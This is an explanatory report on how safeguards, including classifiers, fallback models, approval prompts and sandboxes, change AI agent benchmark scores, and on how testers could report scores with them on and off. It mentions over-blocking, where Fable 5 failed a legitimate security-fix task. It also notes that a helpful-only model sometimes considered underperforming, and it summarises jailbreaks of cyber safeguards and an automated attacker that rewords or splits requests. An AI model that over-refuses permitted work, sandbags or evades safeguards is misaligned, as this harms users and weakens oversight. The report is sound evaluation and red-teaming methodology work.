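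This distinction matters especially for tasks like LatchBio's, which the classifiers often block partway through. The company recommends a fallback so that users don't lose their progress. A score with fallback then combines two models' work on the same task, and nobody can divide the credit for a pass between them. Testers can at least report how many blocked tasks switched to the fallback model on the first request, since that model did all the work on those.

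Retries lower the block rate. In Inspect, one type of agent retries a refused request three times by default, while another stops at the first refusal. The same model could have fewer blocked tasks with the first agent, so testers who publish a block rate should state how many retries they allowed.

Inspect records the number of fallbacks in each trial and the model that produced each response, so a tester can calculate all three scores from a single run with the fallback on. The count includes fallbacks by any model used in the trial, so a security benchmark with an AI grader could record a fallback when only the grader's request was flagged. When a fallback succeeds, the API doesn't report which classifier blocked the original request, so a tester who wants block rates by subject has to repeat the blocked tasks without a fallback.

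Inspect has an option to turn refusals into errors, and a trial that ends in an error does not go to the grader in the usual way. If the tester averages only the graded trials, the score excludes the blocked tasks.

### Rules since June

Testers have disclosed more since Fable 5's launch but have not settled on one scoring rule. Vals AI's September results for Fable 5.1 are the most complete. They give scores with and without credit for fallbacks on each benchmark where fallbacks made a difference, along with the number of affected tasks for SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They also show effects outside security and biology. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 6.67% with credit for fallbacks and 5.83% without it, a drop of about an eighth.

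Even there, readers have to check which rule produced a ranking. Vals AI uses the score with fallback for SRE Bench in its list of results, where Fable 5.1 is tenth of 37 models. An entry of 5.83% in the same list matches the stricter score on Harvey's benchmark, so the list may mix the two rules.

Artificial Analysis still publishes blended scores and now includes the fallback in the model's name. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists the model as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". Readers can see from the label that another model may have contributed, but not how much.

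Google DeepMind disclosed its safeguards for Agents' Last Exam in October. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a listing of published scores, records 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon with "safety filters on". Without a block rate, readers can't tell whether the filters stopped many tasks or none.

The current leaderboard for that benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has even less information about safeguards. It lists each model's effort level, harness, pass rate, partial-credit score, running time and output tokens, but not its fallbacks. Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 may have handled some of its requests. The benchmark now has 122 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra is one task behind at 42.6%. A single blocked task could have changed their order, and the leaderboard would not show that the task had been blocked.

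*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June launch on the forum LessWrong, suggested publishing a "hit safeguard %" for every benchmark. A leaderboard that already lists the pass rate with fallback and the number of tasks would need two more columns, one for the number of tasks that used a fallback and one for how many of those passed. Readers could then calculate the score under any of the rules.

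## How can the effect of safeguards be separated from the rest of the harness?

Fallback counts show how often a vendor's classifiers interrupted a test, but they don't cover approval prompts, sandboxes or tool limits. Comparing the same model's scores in Claude Code and in a plain evaluator scaffold doesn't isolate the effect of those safeguards, because the two harnesses also differ in their prompts, tools, handling of long sessions and time limits on commands. Claude Code can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are extra copies of the model that work separately. Any of these differences can change the score.

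The tester may not know about some of the differences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, notes that some agent tools set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways the tester cannot determine or correct.

A score gap between two harnesses does not by itself show the effect of safeguards. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a minimal scaffold. The benchmark's developers built Terminus 2 as a neutral testbed because many harnesses suit particular models, especially when one company makes both (*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, 2026). Safeguards could have contributed to the 2.7-point gap if the two harnesses handled flagged requests differently. But GPT-5.5 also scored lower in Terminus 2 than in OpenAI's Codex, by 5.2 points, so the advantages of a vendor's own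 harness could explain the whole gap. Chance could also explain it, since each Fable 5 score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Outright refusals probably did not cause many of the failures in Terminus 2. In Anthropic's own test, the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of Fable 5's trials. If the same share of trials had ended in refusals in Terminus 2, the score would have been around 70%. The actual score was higher, so either a fallback was on or the classifiers fired less often.

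### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compared the two products with its own scaffolds. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and a third group compares the proposals. Only the highest-rated action runs. METR had already tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which preliminary results suggested were the better METR scaffolds for those models. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

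METR changed the products slightly, adding messages about how many tokens the agent had left and retries for requests that timed out. It also read transcripts from tasks where a product did much worse than METR's scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It checked all the runs for cheating.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex differed significantly from the METR scaffold it was compared with. METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The Codex result leans towards Triframe, but a conventional significance test would require a figure below 2.5%.

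The products might have needed more tokens than METR allowed, which was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every harness. The performance of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off when METR plotted it against tokens used. METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report to a user who did not exist, with offers such as committing the changes to Git. METR suspects that the model was in an unfamiliar situation because no one replied to it. METR also thinks that both products might do moderately better if told not to give up early. Stopping to make an offer can leave work unfinished, just as an unanswered approval prompt can, even if nothing has blocked the agent.

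METR also notes that it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use Codex better, although it doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon. It adds that its software for running the two products was still rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its agents worked alone. METR does not report the permission settings, so the comparison covers each product as a whole.

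An earlier METR evaluation found a larger gap. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, though the tasks differed slightly. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for different workflows. Blocked commands could produce a similar drop, and it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the time horizon alone.

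### What a null result can hide

Claude Code's safeguards may have affected its score despite the even result. Its instructions and subagents could have raised Opus 4.5's score by as much as its permission layer lowered it. If METR ran the product with its permission checks off, as testers often do in containers, the result does not measure their effect.

A harness can also help on one benchmark and not on another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. Mini-SWE-agent has no permission layer, so if safeguards were the main difference, it should have scored higher. Codex had no such advantage over Triframe on METR's tasks. A tester therefore cannot measure the harness effect on one benchmark and subtract it from a score on another.

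Sometimes the harness affects token use more than the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six score comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. A permission layer could have the same kind of effect if the agent found a way around every denial but took extra steps to do so. The score would then fall only if the token or time limit was tight.

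### Memory and time limits as rival explanations

The largest gaps between harnesses have come from memory settings. One example is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out, where safeguards are unlikely to affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in its Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The best score rose to 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's features, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%. According to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes, that score also came from an adapted harness, and the model scored 70.3% in the standard one.

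In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gives no score for either change alone, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

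Time limits are harder to separate from safeguards because both can leave a task half-finished. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists one Terminus 2 configuration at 64.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. About 21% of that configuration's trials timed out, so if none of those trials passed, timeouts accounted for nearly three-fifths of the failures. A safeguard can also cause a timeout if the agent spends too long working around a denial. The tester can check for this by repeating the comparison with a much longer limit. If the loss from safeguards shrinks, they were mainly slowing the agent down, but if it stays the same, they were probably blocking something the task required.

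Terminal-Bench's developers took a similar approach when preparing version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then set limits that would not affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than version 3.0, which makes refusals easier to study. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the output limit.

### A two-by-two test

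The most direct way to separate the effect of safeguards from that of the rest of the harness is to run the same model in two harnesses, each with safeguards off and on. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator scaffold | 66% | 62% | −4 points |
| Product harness | 76% | 66% | −10 points |
| Effect of the product harness | +10 points | +4 points | |

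The full table shows that the safeguards and the product harness have opposite effects, which cancel out between the unrestricted scaffold and the product as customers receive it. Both score 66%, so a tester who compared only those two would conclude that nothing had changed. The main effect of safeguards is their average effect across the two harnesses, −7 points. The main effect of the product harness is +7 points. The interaction is the difference between the safeguards' effects in the two harnesses. It is −6 points here because safeguards lower the product's score by 6 points more than the scaffold's.

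Because of the interaction, no single number describes how much the safeguards lower the score, so the tester should publish all four scores. A customer who has already chosen the product needs to know about the 10-point loss, while a researcher using the scaffold needs to know about the 4-point loss.

Safeguards could interact with the rest of the harness because the product encourages longer runs, which give the safeguards more chances to block something. The harness can also change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to the instructions for harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. The same model could therefore refuse at different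 rates in a harness that keeps a long history and in one that trims it. Hadeliya and colleagues could not fully separate the models' own refusals from providers' filters, and they suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

Interactions can also arise because scores can't go below 0 or above 100%. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than 1 point in the adapted one, where the low-effort score was already 98%. A safeguard test needs tasks on which all four scores are well away from 0 and 100%.

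To switch the safeguards on in both harnesses, the tester has to build a copy of the product's permission layer for the scaffold, perhaps by applying the same list of forbidden commands to the scaffold's command-line tool. The copy won't match exactly if the two harnesses have different tools. Network restrictions are easier because the tester can apply the same ones to both containers. An endpoint classifier already screens requests from both harnesses, but only the vendor can turn it off.

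Existing results fill only parts of such a table. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 give one row, since both models ran in a stripped-down Claude Code. Fable 5's scores in Claude Code and Terminus 2 give the safeguards-on column, but for a different model and benchmark version.

### Making the comparison reliable

The tester should log every denial, refusal, fallback and timeout, and the step at which it happened. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) documents timeouts and cybersecurity-related interruptions separately for its Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs. The log should also cover the grader. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* test, Pi and OpenCode gave the agent one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, the grader crashed after the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own copy. Without the log, a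 tester could easily mistake such failures for an effect of the permission layer.

Turning off one layer at a time shows which safeguards affect the score, but it can miss layers that overlap. If a permission rule forbids downloads and the sandbox also has no network access, downloads stay blocked until both restrictions are removed. The tester should therefore also run a version with all the layers off.

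Measuring a small difference in scores takes many repeated runs. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared two versions of an agent, mostly with three passes through an 89-task benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the new version scored 2.25 points higher at one effort level and 1.50 points lower at another. Testing at only one of those levels could have led to the wrong conclusion about the new version.

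Estimating the interaction takes the most data because the estimate combines the errors of all four scores. In the invented example, 200 independent trials per cell would give the 6-point interaction a standard error of 6.6 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 960 trials per cell, or more than 3,800 in total. Using the same tasks in every cell and comparing results task by task can reduce the number of trials needed. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* test, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run passed, compared with 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the scaffold. If the task share were similar here, the reduction could be about a third.

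Results can also depend on the test date and product version, since vendors retune classifiers and change default permission modes. The tester can fix the harness version but usually not the version of an endpoint classifier. Running all four cells over the same days, in mixed order, prevents a change at the endpoint from affecting only one of them.

### Models trained to refuse less

Turning off classifiers and approval prompts leaves the model's own refusals in place. For open-weight models, other developers publish variants that refuse less, and a tester can compare a variant with the official model in the same harness. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) did this with four pairs of models.

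David and Gervais's 30 security tasks included finding a planted flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it and confirming that a repair worked. Each model attempted every task five times, with the same tools and budgets as the model it was paired with, and automatic checks determined whether each attempt succeeded. The models also attempted 12 ordinary coding tasks. If refusals were lowering scores, the variants should have done better on the security tasks but not on the ordinary coding tasks.

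| Model | Security: official | Security: variant | Ordinary coding: official | Ordinary coding: variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% | 10.7% | 0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |

The Gemma variants did better on security but gained even more on ordinary coding. The official 31B model also never visibly refused a security task, and telling it that the work was authorized and defensive did not help. Its reports were less likely to name the right function or other evidence from the code. David and Gervais had decided to attribute a gap to safety training only if ordinary coding showed no comparable gap, so they could not attribute the Gemma gap to safety training.

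They also ran a full two-by-two comparison on ten of the tasks, testing the official Gemma 31B and its variant in two harnesses. One harness accepted only correctly formatted tool requests, while the other repaired some common mistakes. Each combination of model and harness had 50 runs.

| | Official: successes | Variant: successes | Official: evidence score out of 5 | Variant: evidence score out of 5 |
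|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict harness | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 3.84 |
| Repairing harness | 0 | 10 | 3.36 | 4.42 |

In the strict harness, David and Gervais attributed all 50 of the official model's failures to tool use. A tester using only that harness would have seen a 3.6-point gap in the evidence score and might have blamed safety training. Repairing the requests reduced that gap to 1.1 points but increased the gap in successes from 5 runs to 10, so the sign of the interaction depended on the measure.

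David and Gervais do not consider the variants clean counterfactuals, meaning copies that differ from the official models only in how readily they refuse. The variants' makers may also have changed other abilities or how instructions need to be formatted. The Llama variant had tool failures in 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the official model. So neither the Llama variant's lower score nor the Gemma gains are evidence of how refusals affect security work.

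Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models avoid this problem because they share weights. But this means they also share refusal training, so the gap between their scores measures only the effect of the added safeguards.

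## Should scores be reported with safeguards removed, in place or both?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, so Anthropic could have published scores for both on every benchmark in its June summary. It did so for four of the 22 and reported one model for the other 18. Most of the scores for mathematics, web search and academic questions come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, while most of those for office work come from Fable 5 with safeguards on. There is a case for each approach, depending on what the reader wants to decide.

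### The case for testing without safeguards

Anthropic ran its June cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and gave two reasons. The underlying model's ability matters most to Anthropic's risk assessment, and some approved customers get the model without the safeguards. The first reason applies to anyone who sets a danger threshold, a level of ability above which a model needs stronger protection, because they have to know what the model could do if that protection failed.

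Safeguards sometimes fail. Testers at UK AISI found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious agent task, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company needed five days to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards.

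Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy with no classifiers. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

The vendor can also loosen a classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August, or lift it for some customers. A threshold based on the score with safeguards in place would need rechecking after every such change, while the score with safeguards removed should stay the same as long as the weights do. Such a threshold would also be circular, because the classifiers lower the score, and the low score then suggests that the model is harmless and doesn't need them.

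For some biology tests, Anthropic removed the model's harmlessness safeguards as well as the classifiers. Its expert red-teamers, who look for dangerous uses, worked with an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model. This goes further than an unrestricted score, which still includes the model's own refusals. Even the helpful-only version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, although Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

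*Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises the main objection, which is that a score without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. A company deciding whether to give Fable 5 to its programmers learns little from Mythos 5's success at writing exploits. A high unrestricted score also shows only that a model needs safeguards, and the vendor needs other tests to find out whether they work.

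### The case for testing with them

According to the same article, evaluators should measure how much of a model's capability reaches its users, and report what a developer can count on in practice. Vals AI did something close to this in June, when it let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, as a customer with a fallback model would.

Testing the served product also shows where over-blocking causes legitimate tasks to fail. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tested 17 models on programming tasks. One task was worded like a penetration-test report, which lists security flaws for developers to repair. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every flaw in the same report. Their overall scores were close, at 90% and 92%, so a developer who looked only at the totals would have missed the problem. The project suspects that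 Fable 5 mistook a security task for a security problem but does not say whether a classifier or the model itself was responsible. If it was a classifier, Mythos 5 would probably have passed, and a developer relying on that result would not have expected Fable 5 to fail.

If vendors published only unrestricted scores, false alarms would not lower their leaderboard results. Vendors' own measures of over-refusal may not reveal these false alarms either. Anthropic gave Fable 5 benign prompts on sensitive subjects, with its classifiers and fallback active, and recorded a refusal rate of 0.01% on the API. But Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two tests used very different questions. Anthropic's were single prompts spread across 16 policy areas, and it may not have counted a question as refused if the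 fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered it.

A claim that a release is safe also applies to the whole system. Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe enough for the public but restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It made different decisions because of the classifiers, so testing only Mythos 5 can't show whether Fable 5 is safe enough for the public.

One weakness of the as-served score is that it changes whenever the vendor adjusts a classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concedes that such a score is a moving target. Anthropic describes its Fable 5 results on harmful requests as a "point-in-time snapshot", because it updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models. Classifiers also differ between models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Comparing the two models as served therefore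 partly measures the difference between their classifiers.

The as-served score is also a poor guide to what a determined misuser could do. An agent in an ordinary benchmark doesn't try to defeat the classifier, whereas an attacker can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or start again after a block. Anthropic built an automated attacker that did this, with up to 400 turns per run. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short offensive tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. A vendor needs this kind of test to support a safety claim.

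### An early proposal to publish both

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organization FAR.AI argued in the post *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that AI companies should report two kinds of evaluation. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities before the company adds safety measures. A post-mitigation evaluation tests whether those measures work, including against people trying to defeat them. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies and regulators to use the results together. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the position paper behind the post, argues that publishing both would support informed policy decisions.

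A post-mitigation evaluation in this sense measures how often a system complies with dangerous requests, while an as-served score measures how much of a benchmark the system completes. A product that refused everything could do well on the evaluation and score zero on the benchmark.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the proposal with a grid of capability against compliance. To measure capability, they gave four models questions from WMDP-Chem, a dataset that tests potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge without setting off safety filters. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied. They counted a model as highly capable if it answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, and as too compliant if it complied with more than 20% of the requests.

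| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | What the grid suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | OpenAI should strengthen the safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Access through an API is acceptable if the weights stay secure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Broader access may be safe |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Broader access may be safe |

Comparisons between the models support using both measures. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often, a difference that a capability test alone would have missed. A compliance test alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief would gain much more from o1's weights. No model combined low capability with high compliance. Such a model could be safe only because it was weak, and the same safeguards might not be enough for a stronger successor.

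Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds arbitrarily, and they present the grid as an illustration. Any compliance threshold between 15% and 50% gives the same result, but changing the capability threshold can move models between groups. At 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move into the same group as o1. At 80%, none of the four models would count as highly capable, and GPT-4o's compliance would seem much less worrying.

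They also had no access to the models without safeguards, so the accuracy figures come from the public versions. That was a reasonable substitute in 2025, when mild questions passed through the filters. It would have worked badly for Fable 5 in June 2026, when the classifiers blocked more than a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond, an ordinary science test.

At the time of the post, most companies did not report both pre-mitigation results (safeguards removed) and post-mitigation results (safeguards in place). Bowen and colleagues found both for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define the term or publish post-mitigation results. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 had only post-mitigation results. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

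Anthropic's 2026 reports come much closer to the proposal. The June report includes dangerous-capability tests run without safeguards and several attempts to break the safeguards. It also compares both models on single harmful requests, where Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app raised Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, so on this test the prompt made more difference than the added classifiers. Anthropic and other developers still rarely publish paired capability scores.

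### Cost, access and confusion

Running every benchmark twice would be expensive. Vals AI spent $1,481 testing Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, which has only five tasks in autonomous AI research, so a second run with safeguards off would have brought the total to about $3,000. But a second run is often unnecessary, because the block rate limits how much removing the classifiers can raise the score. A tester can run the model with safeguards on first and pay for a run without them only if the largest possible increase would affect a decision.

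This shortcut works less well for approval prompts and sandboxes. An agent may take a slower route around a denied command and run out of time later, so counting blocked actions doesn't put a limit on how much the score dropped. A tester would need to run at least a sample of tasks both with and without these safeguards.

Access is a more serious obstacle, because only the vendor can switch off an endpoint classifier. An outside tester can still publish the as-served score and the block rate, and the vendor can add the unrestricted score. Creating a helpful-only model, which refuses less, for such tests is a security risk because someone could steal or misuse it. This risk is a weak reason to withhold unrestricted capability scores when the vendor already has such a model, as Anthropic does. If the vendor worries about revealing too much, it can follow Bowen and colleagues' minimum standard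 and state only whether the model exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold the vendor set in advance.

Reporting two scores could also confuse readers, but mixing them in a single column is worse. Anthropic's June summary gives Mythos 5 a score of 16.9% on the Legal Agent Benchmark and Fable 5 a score of 13.3%. The 3.6-point gap is not a reliable measure of the safeguards' effect, because the two models attempted different tasks. Mythos 5 attempted the full public set, and Fable 5 attempted a separate set held back by Harvey, the legal AI company behind the benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public set and 10.4% on the held-back one, so the two sets are not interchangeable.

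A leaderboard for customers can avoid most of this confusion by ranking models on the as-served score and listing the unrestricted score in a separate, labeled column. A risk assessment should do the reverse. If a model has no unrestricted score, it is better to leave that cell empty than to fill it with the as-served score.

### Which layers belong in which score

The labels "with safeguards" and "without safeguards" are too broad, because users can remove some layers and not others. Anyone who runs Claude Code on their own computer can normally turn off the approval prompts, and a person planning an attack would do so. A low score with the prompts on is therefore poor evidence that the product is safe. Ordinary users of Fable 5 can't turn off its classifiers, so there is a much stronger case for keeping them on in a test of what the public can do with it.

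| Layer | Who can remove it | Test of the model's dangerous ability | Test for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The user, unless an administrator controls them | Off | Set as the customer will use them |
| Product sandbox and tool limits | The user, unless an administrator controls them | Off, with the tester's own containment in place | Set as the customer will use them |
| Endpoint classifier | The vendor | Off | On |
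| Fallback | The user on the API, but nobody outside the vendor on some Claude interfaces | Off | Set as on the customer's interface |
| Model refusal | The vendor, or anyone who can retrain an open-weight model | Reduced with a helpful-only version, where one exists | Left in place |

Who controls a layer depends on the setting. If a company's administrator forbids network access, an employee may be unable to change that sandbox setting, but an attacker with a personal account could. Users of an open-weight model can remove even the model's own refusals, and if they run it on their own machines, their requests don't pass through a vendor's classifier. A test of how dangerous an open-weight model is should therefore assume that neither safeguard will be in place when someone misuses it.

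Approval prompts also complicate tests for customers, because they need a person to answer them and benchmark runs are usually unattended. Customers accept nearly all of these prompts, so for a customer who will supervise the agent, a test that approves every request is closer to normal use than one that denies them all. However, it also approves the requests a person would have refused. For a customer who will leave the agent alone overnight, the denials would also occur in normal use, so the score should include their effect.

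Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly distinguishes augmentation, where a person stays involved, from automation, where the agent works alone. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough for augmentation but not for automation. They recommend that evaluators state which of the two a result is meant to support. Naming the permission mode would help readers check that the test matches the claim.

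### One model, two decisions

Anthropic's Firefox test shows how much the choice of score can matter. In each of 250 trials, the model received known crashes in an older version of the browser and had to turn one into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials. Opus 4.8, whose cybersecurity results Anthropic treats as a guide to Fable 5's, succeeded in 8.8%.

Suppose a vendor has a rule, similar to the thresholds in companies' safety policies, that any model able to build a working exploit in at least half of trials needs strict classifiers and tighter security for its weights. The model's unrestricted score is far above that threshold, so a vendor using it would keep the protections. If the vendor used the as-served score instead, which is far below the threshold, it might conclude that the protections are unnecessary. If it then removed the classifiers, customers would have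 a model that succeeds 88.4% of the time.

A security firm that wants to write exploits for authorized tests faces the opposite risk. If it relies on the 88.4% score, it will buy Fable 5 and get results close to those of Opus 4.8. With the as-served score, it would instead apply for access to Mythos 5 or use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's verification program.

A hospital couldn't use either score to estimate how likely it is that criminals could attack its computers with Fable 5. The automated attacker's 5% success rate is more relevant, but it can't be combined with the 88.4% because Anthropic designed those tasks so that older models could usually complete them. The Firefox test also left out the browser's process sandbox and other defenses, so even the unrestricted score overstates success against a complete browser.

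On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the two models score almost the same, so the vendor and the customer would make the same decisions with either score.

### What a report would have to state

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US, leaves evaluators to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to document their choice and justify it by the purpose of the evaluation. If they tried to jailbreak the model, they should also describe the methods and the effects.

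It also recommends always grading outputs by the same standard, though evaluators can vary how they obtain those outputs if they want each model's best performance. They may adjust prompts to reduce refusals when estimating the upper limit of a model's ability, but should test under conditions that resemble real use when estimating ordinary performance.

The document excludes agents from its scope because of complications such as scaffold design and sandbox configuration. The table compares its advice with what a reader needs to interpret an agent's score.

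| What to state | Why it matters | What the International Network's guidance covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Different providers can serve the same model with different abilities | Asks evaluators to record both |
| Harness and version | Defaults can change with an update | Asks for the version of the evaluation code, but leaves agent scaffolds out of scope |
| Permission mode | It determines which actions the agent can take alone | Not covered |
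| Tools | A missing tool can make a task impossible | Not covered |
| Network access | An offline agent can't download a missing library, while an online one might find the answers | Advises turning off internet access where a task doesn't need it, to prevent cheating |
| Classifiers on or off | It shows whether the vendor could block the model | Asks evaluators to document and justify the choice |
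| Block rate | It shows how much of the score the classifiers could have affected | Suggests searching logs for refusals, but doesn't ask for a published rate |
| Fallback rule | It shows whether another model earned some of the points | Not covered |
| Test date | The vendor can retune a classifier without renaming the model | Mentions timestamps only as an example of metadata |

For agents, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers both language models and agent systems, and its practices are voluntary.

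According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft treats the agent's scaffold as an evaluation setting and addresses stopping rules and budgets for tokens, time and cost. The Princeton researchers describe further practices in the draft, including documenting the settings, considering publishing results for individual tasks, and releasing transcripts. Results for individual tasks would be especially useful here, because a reader could see which tasks the classifiers interrupted and rescore them. Transcripts would help show whether an interruption caused the failure.

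In separate advice on preventing agents from cheating, NIST suggests that each benchmark set standard expectations for what agents can and cannot do. A benchmark's developers could apply this to safeguards by specifying the permission mode and network access for every entry. Score differences between entries would then be less likely to come from the testers' settings. Vendors' classifiers would still differ, so each entry should also include a block rate.

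The Box Commons, which works on safety standards for AI agents, criticizes the draft for treating evaluation as a single event, with no guidance on how often to repeat it or what should trigger a new test. This gap matters for as-served scores. A tester could rerun the affected benchmarks when a vendor announces a classifier change, and rerun a small fixed set of tasks every month to catch unannounced changes. If the block rate on that set changes sharply, the published score is probably out of date.

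Vals AI's entry for Fable 5.1, updated September 1, shows that much of this information fits in a few lines. It lists Anthropic as the provider and Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallbacks, and gives the effort level and an output limit of 128,000 tokens. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it also gives the score under two rules and the number of tasks that used a fallback. An entry for a test inside Claude Code or Codex would also need the product's version, permission mode, available tools and network settings.

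## Who can test a model with its safeguards off?

Most outside testers use a commercial model through an ordinary customer account on the vendor's public endpoint, where the classifiers stay on. Only the vendor's staff and the people it exempts from the classifiers can measure how the model scores without them.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It charges the same for both models, so price isn't the obstacle. Early access also doesn't remove the classifiers. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1 before its release and still ran it with the default fallback to older models.

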